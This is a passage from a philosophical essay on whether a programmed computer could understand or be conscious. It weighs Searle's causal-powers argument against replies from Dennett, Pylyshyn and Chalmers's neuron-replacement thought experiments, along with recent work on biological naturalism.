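The kidney is a good test case for the criterion because physiologists know what kidneys do. By the standard textbook figure, an adult's kidneys filter about 180 litres of fluid out of the blood every day. They return nearly all of it and leave a litre or two of urine, which carries away urea and other waste. Kastrup's iMac could calculate all these volumes without removing any urea from anyone's blood. Filtering blood requires acting on actual blood, so it is not an organisational invariant.

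A reader who commented below Kastrup's essay asked what he would say about a dialysis machine. The machine pumps a patient's blood along one side of a thin membrane, with a specially mixed fluid on the other. Urea crosses the membrane into the fluid, while blood cells and most proteins are too large to pass through. The machine contains no kidney tissue, but it really filters blood. It doesn't do everything a kidney does, though. Kidneys also release a hormone that makes the body produce red blood cells, and many dialysis patients have to take it as a drug. So whether to call the machine an artificial kidney depends on which of a kidney's effects we care about.

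The dialysis machine fits Searle's requirement of equal causal powers well. If understanding is like filtering blood, no program could produce it merely by running, but a machine made of something other than neurons might. The kidney comparison therefore does not support the stronger claim that understanding needs brain tissue.

The machine's pump also needs a controller, which speeds it up when the flow drops and slows it down when the flow rises. Suppose an engineer first simulates both the controller and the pump on her laptop, so no blood moves. She then replaces the simulated pump with a real one and connects the laptop to it and to a real flow sensor. The simulated controller now keeps real blood flowing at a steady rate, which is all a "real" controller would do. Daniel Dennett made this point about oil refineries in an exchange of letters with Searle, which The New York Review of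 Books published in June 1982. He wrote that a computer attached to a refinery really controls it rather than simulating control.

Searle could defend the comparison by appealing to observers again, as he did with the wall that runs WordStar. He might say that calculators add, chess programs play and controllers control only because people treat them as doing so. On this view, simulations succeed only where there is nothing intrinsic to reproduce, and understanding is intrinsic. He may be right about addition, where someone has to take the symbols as standing for numbers. The claim is harder to believe about the pump, because if a tube kinks and the flow drops, the laptop restores the flow whatever anyone takes it to be doing.

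Understanding, in the sense of competence, resembles the controller. A system that gives the right answers and acts on instructions has real effects on the people and things around it, whether or not we call it a simulation. According to Dennett's letter, Searle had admitted in conversation that a program on a silicon chip could in principle duplicate all the brain's control over a human body. Dennett thought a body with such a chip would have a mind in the only sense that makes any sense. Searle replied in The New York Review of Books that two systems can have the same external effects while working on different internal principles, as steam and electric locomotives can pull the same train at the same speed.

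The locomotives are an awkward example for Searle because the electric one also pulls the train. They support him only if understanding is more like burning coal than like pulling, which it might be. Conscious grasp in particular could be an internal process that a brain uses to produce its answers but a computer doesn't need. But a simulated kidney leaves out what matters about a kidney because it doesn't remove urea from the blood. Nobody has identified a comparable omission for conscious grasp, and it isn't obvious what one would look like for content.

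In *AI won't be conscious, and here is why*, Kastrup (2023) also objects to the whole idea of matching a brain with a computer. The brain is moist, carbon-based and powered by a chemical fuel called ATP, while the computer is dry, silicon-based and powered by electricity. He argues that the two look alike only if we ignore these differences and compare abstract patterns of information flow, which he calls an arbitrary choice. But a kidney and a dialysis machine also look nothing alike, and it isn't arbitrary to say that both filter blood, because we know that filtering doesn't depend on the differences between them. Kastrup is right that functionalists need a similar justification for ignoring the differences between brains and computers, but listing those differences doesn't show that they can't give one.

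### Milk, liquids and causal dependence

Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, thought the example of lactation was irrelevant. Milk is defined by its physical and chemical properties, so a program can't produce any. Pylyshyn asked whether Searle thought intentionality was also a substance that the brain secretes, in which case we might test for it by titrating brain tissue, a method chemists use to measure how much of a substance a solution contains. He added that people could make synthetic milk by a process quite unlike a cow's.

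Searle answered that he did not think intentionality was a fluid. In his view, beliefs and experiences are states, processes and events that the brain causes and that exist in its structure. He compared them to the elasticity of an inflated tyre and, in his letter to Dennett, to the liquidity of water. Liquidity is a feature of the water as a whole, not an extra juice that the molecules squeeze out, and it results from how they behave.

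This is a good answer to the charge about secretion. Something can depend on chemistry without being a chemical, and Pylyshyn's joke about titration doesn't account for that possibility. But causal dependence on a mechanism doesn't show that the mechanism is necessary, even if it is sufficient. Addition in a pocket calculator depends on transistors, but addition can be done without them. Liquidity is an intermediate case, since mercury and alcohol can be liquid as well as water, but a simulation of water molecules is not liquid.

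Searle also argued that defenders of what he called strong AI have to treat cognition as the only known biological process that is completely independent of its biochemistry, unlike cell division, digestion, photosynthesis and lactation. Such an exception would be surprising. But we identify most of the processes on his list by the substances they make or break down. Cognition would seem less exceptional if the list included the heart's rhythm, which an electronic pacemaker can set, or the reflexes that keep blood pressure steady. Cognition might belong with either group, and we can't tell which from the list.

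He suspected that people exempt the mind because of a lingering dualism, the belief that mind and matter are separate. He argued that anyone who thinks the mind consists of formal processes must also think it has no intrinsic connection with the brain's physical properties. In a sense this is true, but the same person can say this about a console game and the chips in the original console without believing that the game could be played without any hardware.

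### Rain inside the simulation

Douglas Hofstadter and Dennett are associated with a different reply, that a simulated storm *is* wet for simulated people. On this view, we stay dry because we are outside the simulation.

On one interpretation, this is true but doesn't affect the argument. In a detailed enough simulation, a rainstorm could raise the number that represents how wet a person's coat is, and the simulated person could then go indoors. The storm would have the right effects on other simulated things, but there would still be no water in the computer. On a stronger interpretation, the simulated person feels wet. But she can feel wet only if simulated people have experiences, which is what is in dispute. Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation has the same problem. As Seth points out, Bostrom assumes that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious.

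The reply does show that we were looking for the wrong kind of evidence. Even if functionalism is true and a simulated person really can understand stories, simulated rain would not fall on us, because functionalists have never said that water is an organisational invariant. We would also stay dry if functionalism is false. Since both sides expect this result, it can't count in favour of either.

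A simulated storm produces no water, but a simulated speaker produces real sentences that people can read, argue with and act on. The comparison between storms and conversations also hides this difference. Producing such sentences is enough to make the simulated speaker competent, although a defender of the brain-physics objection can still say that the sentences have only the meaning readers give them.

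### Two senses of "information processing"

A seemingly obvious reply is that minds should behave differently from storms in a simulation because brains and computers both process information, while fires and rainstorms don't. On this view, a computer that runs the same program as a brain does the same information processing, and the processing is what matters. Searle expected this reply, and his answer to it is much stronger than his rainstorm argument.

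Searle argued that the word "information" is ambiguous. When a person works out 2 + 2, she processes information in a sense that involves intentionality, because she knows what the numerals mean. A computer that merely manipulates symbols doesn't process information in this sense, because it can print "4" without knowing that "4" means anything. In a looser sense, anything we can describe as taking information in, transforming it and putting information out is processing information. That includes computers, but also typewriters, stomachs, thermostats and hurricanes. Neither sense identifies something that brains and computers share but storms lack.

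This ambiguity is a serious problem for a common argument: thinking is information processing, simulated information processing is still information processing, and so simulated thinking is thinking. The first premise is plausible in the demanding sense of "information processing" and the second in the undemanding sense, but the conclusion follows only if both use the same sense. A functionalist therefore has to show either that the computer's symbols mean something to the computer, as the demanding sense requires, or that thinking involves nothing more than information processing in the undemanding sense.

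She can look for a sense in between. A chess program stores the position of every piece. If someone secretly changes the stored position of a pawn, the program chooses its later moves as if the pawn were on the new square. The stored item stands in for the pawn in everything the program does next, and we can find this out by interfering with the machine, without deciding how to interpret it. Nothing in a hurricane stands in for anything else like this. Searle's undemanding sense leaves out this difference between computers and hurricanes.

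But the new sense of "information processing" doesn't establish that a state is about anything in its own right. A thermostat processes information in a crude version of this sense, since the bend in its metal strip stands in for the temperature of the room, and most people doubt that it has beliefs about the room. Brains and chess programs may have far more of this organisation than thermostats do, but it remains to be shown that more of it, or some special arrangement of it, makes a state be about a pawn in its own right. Functionalists think it does, but they can't show this just by pointing out that brains and computers both process information.

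Searle's dilemma doesn't refute them either. It shows that calling something information processing doesn't settle whether it understands. His further claim, that the computer's "4" means nothing to the computer, is only as strong as the Chinese room argument it comes from.

### Birds and aeroplanes

A similar problem came up when Kastrup debated the philosopher Susan Schneider in January 2023. Kastrup asked why humans can't fly by flapping their upper limbs if birds can. He meant that brains and computers are different things and needn't share every property. Schneider replied that the Wright brothers would never have tried to build an aeroplane if they had believed that only birds could fly.

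Flight, like filtering blood, is a physical process. It requires air and lift, but not feathers. An aeroplane actually flies rather than simulating a bird, while a flight simulator doesn't fly at all. Schneider's example therefore supports the view that a machine could be conscious because of its physical powers much more than the view that running the right program is enough.

Kastrup replied after the debate that Schneider had shown only a logical possibility, and that a nineteenth-century teapot orbiting Saturn is also possible, but nobody should take it seriously without a reason. He is right that we can't infer anything about minds from the fact that addition, sorting or flight can occur in different materials. Those examples refute the premise that a simulation is never the real thing, but it doesn't follow that a simulated mind is a mind. Schneider doesn't claim that it follows. In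 *Machine consciousness is not lunacy*, she says that the idea of conscious AI is coherent, that this doesn't mean conscious machines will ever exist, and that we should wait and see.

Kastrup's demand for reasons applies equally to his own kidney example, which gives no reason to group consciousness with urine. He also argues that future computers will move electric charges around just as today's do, only faster and in a different order, and he can't see how this could make an unconscious machine conscious. He estimates that a house's plumbing already does the work of five to ten transistors, and thinks it would be magical thinking to expect more pipes to make it conscious. But a few billion transistors in the right order can play chess, though ten can't. Engineers can explain how the order makes the difference for chess, but functionalists have no such explanation for consciousness, so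 they need some other argument that the mind is an organisational invariant. The best-known one is a thought experiment about replacing a person's neurons, one at a time, with chips that do the same job.

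## The charge that no mechanism has been given

Searle admitted in 1980 that his claim about the brain's causal powers left the mechanism unspecified. Some of his critics thought this was its main flaw. They argued that nobody can tell that a computer lacks these powers without knowing what they are.

### Naming the right kind of stuff

Pylyshyn (1980) made an early version of this complaint in *The 'causal power' of machines*, published alongside Searle's paper. He observed that Searle never explained what it means for computers to have different causal powers from ours, beyond saying that they cannot have intentionality.

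Pylyshyn reasoned that if every part of one system responds to its inputs exactly as the matching part of another does, but only one system has intentionality, the difference must lie in some physical detail that a description of their functions leaves out. Such details are ordinary. For example, a water gate and a transistor gate have the same functional role, but only the water gate can flood the floor. It is harder to show that such a detail determines whether a state is about hamburgers, and Pylyshyn found no argument for this in Searle's paper.

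Pylyshyn then asked what the right kind of stuff was supposed to be. He listed assemblies of cells, single neurons, protoplasm, protein molecules, atoms of carbon and hydrogen, and elementary particles as possibilities. He wrote that whichever level Searle named, someone could simulate it perfectly well in the wrong kind of stuff.

The question is a good one, but the remark about simulation is weaker than it looks. If someone asks at what level water is wet, we can say the level of molecules. We can also simulate those molecules, but the simulation won't wet anything. So Searle could have named a level, and agreed that a computer can simulate it, without weakening his argument. But he couldn't explain why that level matters, the way chemists explain wetness by how water molecules cling to one another and to surfaces.

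Pylyshyn also argued that the material can't be what matters, because the man who memorises the rules of the Chinese room is made of the right material and still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle can easily answer that the man's brain is the right material but is doing the wrong thing, and that it would produce an understanding of Chinese if he learned the language in the usual way. But then the powers belong to certain processes in the tissue, and the tissue alone isn't enough, so we need to know which processes.

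### Left-handers and the missing evidence

Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, turned the complaint into one about evidence. He was open to the idea that brains have special causal powers, and thought that only organic brains may well be able to run the right programs fast enough to guide a body through the world. But anyone could detect such a power, since a creature without it would keep bumping into things.

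Searle was referring to the brain's power to produce mental states, which he distinguished from its power to produce suitable outputs for given inputs. He allowed that a silicon device might match the brain's outputs perfectly while having no mental states. He said that whether silicon can produce mental states was an empirical question.

Dennett asked how anyone could find out whether silicon chips can produce intentionality. If surgeons found chips in your head, then on Searle's view you would learn that chips can produce it, because you already knew that you had it. But nobody else could learn this from your case. If the surgeons found chips in a stranger's head, the stranger's normal behaviour would, on Searle's view, give you no reason to think that he had a mind. Searle had told Dennett in a letter that the power to control a body is irrelevant by itself.

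The same doubt also applies to ordinary people. Dennett suggested that perhaps only some organic brains produce intentionality, and that left-handers' brains merely imitate the ones that do. Asking left-handers wouldn't help, because they would say they have minds either way. He concluded that, by Searle's own admission, the powers Searle attributes to brains have no telltale effect on behaviour, "internal or external". He used "behaviour" to cover anything observers could detect, including what goes on in someone's gut.

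*The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) has a good answer to the worry about left-handers. Searle had already said that we judge animals partly by what they are made of, and in the book he bases this on the principle that the same causes have the same effects, and similar causes similar effects. Left-handers' brains are very much like right-handers', so we have excellent reason to think that left-handers have minds.

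The principle still can't settle anything about silicon. Searle said his method gives sufficient but not necessary conditions for attributing a mind to something, and that he couldn't prove his table or computer was unconscious.

Dennett's phrase "internal or external" also goes too far. Searle had conceded only that a silicon device might match a brain's *outputs*. He held that in a normal brain, consciousness plays a causal role between the stimulus and the response. In an unconscious device, something else would have to play that role, and an engineer who looked inside could see that the process was different. Observers could therefore find many internal differences, but they could not tell from their findings which of these, if any, was the difference between having a mind and lacking one.

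Searle did propose a way to find out. Suppose neuroscientists discover some factor *x* in all the animals we are confident are conscious, such as monkeys and dogs, and in none that we aren't inclined to call conscious, such as amoebae. Suppose also that people lose consciousness at once when *x* is removed and regain it when *x* is put back. Then we could reasonably conclude that *x* plays a crucial part in causing consciousness. If snakes turned out to have *x* and mites didn't, we could infer that snakes are conscious and mites are not. Searle expected the real story to be messier, but he thought the example showed that we can learn about private experiences through ordinary experiments.

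This is a sensible experiment, and it is Searle's best reply to Dennett. But removing *x* also removes whatever *x* does for the rest of the brain, so the result doesn't show whether the patient needed *x* itself or only something that does the same job. To separate the two, the experimenters would have to replace *x* with a substitute that does its job in a different material. If the patient then went on talking as before, the test still wouldn't settle the disagreement between Searle and the functionalists. A functionalist would say that the job was what mattered, and Searle could say that she had lost consciousness without showing it.

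### Type A and Type B

In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) use this difficulty to divide the views known as biological naturalism. Searle used that name for his view that biological processes cause mental states and that mental states are features of those processes. Klatzmann and Doerig use it for any view that only the right kind of biological system can be conscious.

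According to Type A biological naturalism, engineers could in principle build a machine that processes information just as a brain does, but it would not be conscious because it would be made of the wrong things. Someone who holds this view might think that consciousness depends on whether a circuit's AND gates use electricity or water, even though both kinds of circuit give the same results. Type B biological naturalists think that biology matters because it makes possible some kind of information processing that nothing else could carry out.

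Every version of biological naturalism belongs to one of these types, since biology either provides some unique information processing or it doesn't. Klatzmann and Doerig don't try to sort existing views, because it is often unclear what the defenders of those views would say. Searle seems closest to Type A. He denied that a program would understand Chinese even if it simulated every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and he didn't base this on any failure in the program's information processing.

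Klatzmann and Doerig argue that no experiment could support a Type A view. Their argument, which resembles an earlier one called the unfolding argument, goes roughly as follows:

1. Every test of consciousness depends in the end on what people report or do.
2. If Type A is true, a machine could process information exactly as a conscious brain does.
3. Such a machine would report and do the same things, so it would get the same results on every test.
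4. So no test could show that the brain is conscious and the machine isn't.

Researchers also measure brain activity, but this is consistent with the first premise, because without people's reports and responses we would not know which signals to look for. Anaesthetists, for example, use the bispectral index, a number that a monitor computes from the brain's electrical signals. They trust it because it correlates with how responsive patients are.

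To illustrate the problem, Klatzmann and Doerig imagine surgeons replacing part of a patient's brain that is crucial for consciousness with a chip that does the same information processing. The patient insists that she is still conscious and gives the same results in every experiment. On a Type A view, she may have lost consciousness, or her experience may have changed, but nothing she says or does could reveal it.

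Klatzmann and Doerig think real cases are getting closer to this one. Researchers have implanted electrodes in a blind patient's visual cortex and used them to make the patient see simple forms. We know this only because the patient said so. Klatzmann and Doerig argue that someone with a Type A view must always doubt such reports, because the implant isn't biological.

This example is less of a problem for Type A than they suggest. The electrodes delivered a signal to living cortex, much as a healthy eye would have done, and the cortex processed it. Someone who thinks that experience depends on the chemistry of neurons can accept that the patient saw something, because the neurons were still there. An implant would be a problem for this view only if it took over the work of the cortex.

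The argument about testing is better than the example, but it applies to both sides. If a chip that does the same processing would produce the same reports whether or not the patient stayed conscious, her reports can't show that the chip preserved her consciousness. A functionalist, who thinks that the right processing is enough, has to assume that her reports are still reliable, which is what the Type A theorist questions. Klatzmann and Doerig are right to call Type A "scientifically inert", and they say that it could be true. But no such experiment could prove the functionalist right about that patient against a Type A theorist.

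Type B views are easier to test. To support one, a biological naturalist has to show that the same feature is both unique to biology and matters for consciousness. Klatzmann and Doerig complain that existing proposals tend to support only one of these claims. For example, experiments have linked consciousness to dendritic integration, the way a neuron combines the signals arriving on its different branches, but nobody has shown that the relevant part of this process can't happen in silicon. Other features of brains may be extremely hard to build into machines, but nobody has shown that they matter for consciousness.

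People most often skip the second requirement. Differences between brains and computers are easy to list, and some may be impossible to remove, but it doesn't follow that consciousness depends on any of them. Klatzmann and Doerig want a biological naturalist to predict that consciousness will be present when her chosen feature is present and absent when it isn't. They point to global workspace theory as a model. On that theory, someone sees a target if it triggers a sudden burst of activity across much of the brain, called ignition, and doesn't see it otherwise. Researchers can check this by comparing trials in which people report seeing the target with trials in which they don't.

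A biological naturalist who says that the feature she proposes is enough for consciousness, regardless of its observable effects, has returned to a Type A view. If she specifies the effects and the evidence supports her, her view may be compatible with computational functionalism. A certain kind of information processing might be enough for consciousness but possible only in living things. Functionalists would then be right about what consciousness is, even though no silicon computer would ever be conscious.

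Klatzmann and Doerig discuss only consciousness, but their division is also useful for the other senses of understanding. A Type A view can't be about competence, because a machine that processes information just as a brain does will give the same answers. So anyone who thinks computers can't even be competent needs a Type B argument.

### Replacing neurons with chips

If experiments can't decide between Type A views and functionalism, we might still find that one of them has consequences we can't believe. Pylyshyn looked for such a consequence in 1980. He imagined that someone gradually replaces the cells in your brain with chips, each programmed to respond to its inputs just as the original cell did. If Searle is right, Pylyshyn wrote, you would probably go on speaking exactly as you do now, but you would eventually stop meaning anything by your words, which would become just noises that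 the circuits caused you to make.

Pylyshyn found this astonishing, but he didn't explain what was wrong with it. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, developed the thought experiment into an argument. It is about experience, where Pylyshyn's version was about meaning. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experiences, such as the way red looks or the way a headache hurts. The argument starts with a silicon copy of a person, which Chalmers calls Robot, whose chips affect one another in the same pattern as the person's neurons:

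1. Suppose that Robot has no experiences, because it is made of silicon.
2. We could get from the person to Robot by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job.
3. Somewhere along the way, the person's experience would either vanish suddenly or fade gradually.
4. It would not vanish suddenly.
5. It would not fade gradually.
6. So Robot has experiences after all.

In the first operation, the surgeon replaces a single neuron with a chip. The chip detects the electrical and chemical signals arriving from neighbouring neurons, computes what the old neuron would have done, and sends out the right signals. Once the surgeon has replaced two neighbouring neurons, their chips can communicate digitally, without converting anything back into chemistry. By the end, the brain's biochemistry plays no essential part. Some may doubt that any chip could match a neuron. Chalmers replies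 that if none could, silicon could not copy the brain's organisation, and his principle would not apply to silicon.

The fourth premise looks fairly safe. Suppose the person is at a basketball game, with bright uniforms, shouting fans and a throbbing headache. If her experience vanished suddenly, then replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, would end all of it. Chalmers says this would require an abrupt break in the laws of nature unlike any we know of. In some physical systems a small change has large effects, but the effects still depend continuously on the change, so there are cases in between.

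He also thinks it bizarre that we could turn experience on and off by switching between a neuron and its chip. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, finds this less convincing. Some researchers take seriously the idea that ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them, which we wouldn't notice because we would have no experience during them. But even if unnoticed gaps are common, we would still need to know why one particular neuron should make the difference between a vivid experience and none.

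Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is about halfway between the person and Robot. If experience fades, Joe might see a tepid pink where the original person saw bright red, hear a distant rumble instead of a roar, and feel a mild twinge instead of a headache. But Joe's chips and neurons work together just as her neurons did, so he says that the uniforms are bright red and complains about the noise. As far as we can tell from the way his brain works, he believes what he says. Chalmers finds it implausible that someone could be conscious and thinking clearly, yet wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing.

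### "I'm going totally blind"

Searle had already described a different way for experience to fade, in a passage from *The Rediscovery of the Mind* that Chalmers quotes. Surgeons gradually replace your brain with silicon, and you find your experience shrinking. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to tell them you are going blind, but you hear your own voice say, outside your control, that you see a red object. Your experience eventually shrinks to nothing, while your behaviour never changes.

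Searle's patient knows exactly what is happening to her and is horrified, but her thoughts have no effect on what she says.

Whether this story makes sense depends on what the chips do. Suppose they only preserve her outward behaviour, perhaps by taking over the nerves that control her speech and producing the right words while she panics. This is coherent. Something like it happens in Guillain-Barré syndrome, which Searle mentions elsewhere in the book. Patients with it can be completely paralysed but fully conscious. He rightly used such cases to show that a brain's power to cause consciousness is different from its power to move a body. But in this version of the story, the patient's brain no longer has its original organisation, since the neurons involved in her panic would otherwise have been involved in calmly seeing a red object. The case counts against identifying the mind with outward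 behaviour, but not against a functionalism that includes the steps between stimulus and behaviour.

Suppose that the chips keep the organisation the same throughout, as Chalmers intended. Every remaining neuron then fires as it would have without the surgery. Chalmers objects that there is no room in this brain for the new thoughts. The remaining neurons are doing what they did when she was happily looking at a red object, so they don't seem to be producing the horror, and Searle surely didn't think the chips were. Unless we believe in a mind independent of the brain, it is hard to see where the horror comes from.

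This is a serious problem for Searle, especially given his own principle that the same causes have the same effects. He could reply that the causes differ slightly, because some of the neurons that contributed to her thoughts are gone. That is true, and it makes the story coherent even when the chips preserve her organisation. But we might expect missing causes to remove some of her thoughts. It would be very strange if they gave her a new thought that happened to describe the operation accurately, when nothing in her brain had registered that anything was wrong. For that to happen, there would have to be some unknown law connecting brains with minds.

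A defender of the brain-physics objection would do better to drop the claim that Joe is horrified and accept that he is sincerely mistaken. Chalmers admits that it is also logically possible for Joe's experience to fade without his noticing. But he thinks this is very unlikely in the actual world, because rational people who pay attention can generally judge what they are experiencing.

Some people seem to be badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with blindness denial insist that they can see when they probably have no visual experience. Chalmers replies that something has gone wrong with the way these patients form beliefs, whereas Joe's mind works as well as anybody's. The philosopher Ned Block, whose objection Mogensen reports, answers that on a natural reading something has gone wrong with Joe too, because the processes by which he tells what he is experiencing are misfiring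 completely. Chalmers says that Joe is healthy because he has the same organisation as a healthy person, but this assumes that health depends only on organisation, which is close to what Chalmers is trying to prove.

Block's reply seems fair. We know that people are usually right about whether they see bright red or dull pink, but all the people we learned this from had brains made entirely of neurons. If we already doubt that Robot's reports are reliable, it isn't clear why we should trust reports made when only half the chips are in place. But a defender of Type A has to accept that people could lose most of their experience without noticing, while thinking as clearly as ever, and this counts against the view even if it doesn't refute it.

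### A brain that is only partly a brain

Mogensen thinks an opponent of functionalism can avoid this difficulty by denying that experience has to vanish suddenly or fade. He compares consciousness with water. Water is liquid H<sub>2</sub>O, so another drinkable, transparent liquid wouldn't be water. Similarly, the experience of watching the game may be a certain large-scale pattern of *brain* activity, in which case the same pattern in silicon wouldn't be that experience.

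As the surgeons work, the overall pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that what has the pattern is still a brain. There is no exact number of chips at which a brain stops being one, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. So for Joe, Mogensen suggests, there may be no fact of the matter about whether he is having the original vivid experience. But he is definitely not having a dim one, because a dim experience would be a different pattern of activity, and that pattern isn't there. The four views differ like this:

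| View | Before surgery | Halfway (Joe) | All chips (Robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience vanishes suddenly | Vivid | Vivid or absent, depending on where the cut-off falls | Absent |
| Experience fades | Vivid | Dim, though Joe believes that it is vivid | Absent |
| Mogensen's suggestion | Vivid | Indeterminate whether it is vivid or absent, but definitely not dim | Absent |
| Chalmers's view | Vivid | Vivid | Vivid |

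On Mogensen's suggestion, Joe isn't definitely wrong about anything, and no single neuron makes all the difference. But it assumes that whether someone is conscious can be vague, and that experiences are patterns involving the brain as a whole. Mogensen says both assumptions are controversial.

If he is right, someone who already believes that consciousness is biological can resist Chalmers's argument without claiming anything absurd about Joe. But this doesn't give anyone else a reason to share that belief. Chemists can explain why it matters whether a liquid is made of H<sub>2</sub>O, since its molecules account for how it boils, freezes and dissolves salt. Mogensen's suggestion includes no similar explanation of why it should matter whether a pattern of activity takes place in neurons.

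### Switching back and forth

Chalmers's second argument also covers the possibility that a silicon copy has experiences of a *different* kind. Suppose your silicon copy would see blue where you see red. If we replaced your brain with silicon in ten equal stages, at least one stage would have to produce a noticeable difference, because we can't get from red to blue in ten steps that are all too small to notice.

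A surgeon now builds the chips for that tenth of your brain, installs them alongside your neurons, and adds a switch that connects either circuit to the rest of your brain. You see red when the neurons are connected and blue, or at least some noticeably different colour, when the chips are. If she keeps flipping the switch, the colours dance in front of your eyes. But both circuits affect the rest of your brain in the same way, so you never think or say that anything has changed, even if you are paying close attention. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading, because the changes are large and sudden and happen to a single person.

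Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doesn't find it absurd that we could fail to notice such a change in experience. If the front of your brain receives the same signals whichever circuit is connected, he argues, we should expect introspection to miss the change, even if it is real. A commenter on his post replied that Chalmers had called the scenario very implausible, not contradictory. That is right, but Schwitzgebel's point also makes the scenario less implausible. If we notice changes in our experience through signals inside the brain, we should expect to miss a change that doesn't alter those signals. According to Mogensen, Chalmers has since come to think that the fading argument is the stronger of the two.

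More worryingly, Chalmers also points out that the molecules in your neurons are constantly changing while the neurons go on doing the same jobs. If experience depends on more than organisation, he suggests, the colours you experience may be changing right now without your noticing. A Type A theorist can reply that the new molecules are the same chemical kinds as the old ones, so the relevant chemistry may well stay the same. But she can't be sure until she knows which chemistry is relevant.

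Even if the replacement arguments succeed, they apply only to systems that copy the causal organisation of a conscious brain in fine detail. Chalmers thinks these could include a system much like the Chinese room. We could replace the neurons with tiny people, he says, and then let each person take over the jobs of several others, keeping written records, until one person did everything. He expects this system to be conscious, although the person doing the work would not share its experiences. His conclusion assumes that the written records keep the original pattern of causes, which is easier to doubt when every step has to go through one person. And the replacement arguments give us no reason to think that a program is conscious if it answers questions about hamburgers by some quite different method.

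### Causes without mechanisms

Defenders of the objection can reasonably complain that the demand for a mechanism is too strict. People often know that one thing causes another long before they know how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane and his colleagues showed in 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins. The lack of a known mechanism was no reason to deny in 1920 that aspirin relieves headaches. Similarly, we know from injuries, drugs and anaesthetics that brains produce understanding, and we can be confident of this without a theory of how they do it.

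But the objection also includes a claim about what *computers* can't do. A doctor in 1920 who knew that aspirin relieved headaches could not have known from that alone that a new compound wouldn't. He would have had to test the compound, or know enough about how aspirin worked to see that the compound couldn't do the same. Ibuprofen, developed later, relieves headaches too. We can test how competent computers are, but the two sides disagree about whether any test would count as evidence of content or conscious grasp, and Searle said plainly that good answers wouldn't. That leaves only the mechanism as a way of ruling computers out, so it is fair to ask him for one.

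A second defence is that a claim can be true even if nobody can test it. Searle pointed out that an "empirical" fact can mean either a fact about how the world happens to be or one that any competent observer could check. Some birds navigate by the earth's magnetic field. If they feel anything as they do, there is a fact about what it feels like, but we have no standard test that would reveal it. So Dennett's complaint that nobody could gather shared evidence about silicon minds doesn't show that there is no fact about them.

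This is correct, so we can't use the argument about testing to dismiss Type A views as false. But we also can't conclude from Type A views that computers don't understand. Someone who says silicon might lack a power we could never detect has only described a possibility, and Searle's critics could just as easily describe the opposite one.

The defenders' best point is that functionalists have no mechanism for consciousness either. Chalmers argues that a copy with the right organisation would be conscious as a matter of natural law, but he doesn't claim to know which kinds of organisation produce experience. He says that a more fundamental theory would have to explain why his principle holds. He also notes that experience seems just as strange arising from a hundred billion neurons as from a population of people passing signals. Klatzmann and Doerig likewise say that biological naturalists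 and computational functionalists face the same unsolved problem of working out which kinds of information processing matter.

So the demand for a mechanism applies to both sides. A functionalist who says that a particular computer consciously understands what it reads needs to explain why its organisation is the right kind. Someone who says that no programmed computer could do so needs to explain what they all lack. Someone who says only that she doesn't know has made neither claim, so she can't be criticised for not giving a mechanism.

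### Four questions for any candidate

Anyone who proposes a physical process that brains have and computers lack should be able to answer four questions about it:

1. What is the process?
2. What does it contribute to understanding, in the sense of competence, content or conscious grasp?
3. Why would a computer running a program lack it, or lack anything else that could make the same contribution?
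4. What evidence is there that it makes this contribution?

These questions are not unusually demanding, since we can answer all of them when someone asks why a simulation of blood can't keep a person alive. Haemoglobin in red blood cells picks up oxygen in the lungs and releases it in the rest of the body, where cells need it to release energy from food. A computer that simulates haemoglobin doesn't move any oxygen. We have evidence that this process matters, because carbon monoxide takes oxygen's place on the haemoglobin, and people who breathe enough of it die.

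By contrast, Searle's example of thirst names a process and gives some evidence that it matters, but leaves the second and third questions unanswered.

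## How much physical detail the brain's information processing uses

Physics might matter to understanding because it makes brains fast. Dennett complained that nobody could ever detect the causal powers Searle attributed to brains. In the same essay, he agreed that the brain's physical powers matter, but thought they matter because they let a creature respond to the world in time.

Dennett separated two claims that people easily confuse. Proposition S, which is Searle's, is that no program could by itself produce mental states with content, as a human brain does. Proposition D is that nobody could program an electronic digital computer to control the quick, intelligent activity of a normal human being. Dennett called S incoherent. He wasn't convinced that D was true, but thought it would be foolish to bet against it.

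Neither claim follows from the other. If D is false, someone could build a robot that behaves just like a person, but S could still be true and the robot could have no mental states. If D is true because chips are too slow, S could still be false, because a faster machine running the same program might have a mind.

Dennett accepted that last possibility. He imagined two machines that run the same program, one of them about a million times slower because it is made of beer cans tied together with string. Only the fast machine could guide a body through the world, so he thought we might say that it literally had a mind and not say the same of the slow one. He didn't think anything mysterious happens above a certain speed. If the rest of the world slowed down by the same factor, the beer-can machine could guide a body just as well.

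Speed therefore contributes to competence, but it is harder to see how it could help determine what a thought is about, unless we agree with Dennett that having a mind is a matter of controlling behaviour. If someone took a week to form the belief that a hamburger was burned, her belief would still seem to be about the hamburger.

### Molecules that compute

Most of Dennett's remarks about speed support only the claim that parallel hardware is needed. Serial computers are often too slow for tasks such as recognising patterns. But engineers can build parallel hardware from electronics, which carry signals much faster than nerve fibres do. To make D plausible, Dennett needed a reason why even parallel electronics would be too slow.

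He found one in a suggestion about molecules, which he admitted was highly speculative. Each neuron might be a tiny computer that uses its enzymes and other large molecules to work out when to fire. The biologist Jacques Monod had written about the "cybernetic" power of a cell with hundreds or thousands of such molecules. A chip that simulated the neuron would then have to simulate the molecules too, and its parts would be bigger than the molecules and perhaps slower. The chip might therefore fail to keep up with the neuron, even though neurons fire slowly by electronic standards.

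The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told Dennett that this couldn't work. A molecule can change its state very quickly, but a neuron's firing is a far larger event. To influence it, the molecule's effect would have to spread through the cell by diffusion and grow by orders of magnitude, which would take long enough to cancel the time saved by using molecules. Other neuroscientists were less sure that signals inside a cell could travel only by diffusion, but they had no alternative to offer. Dennett concluded that the argument was "inconclusive at best, and very likely forlorn".

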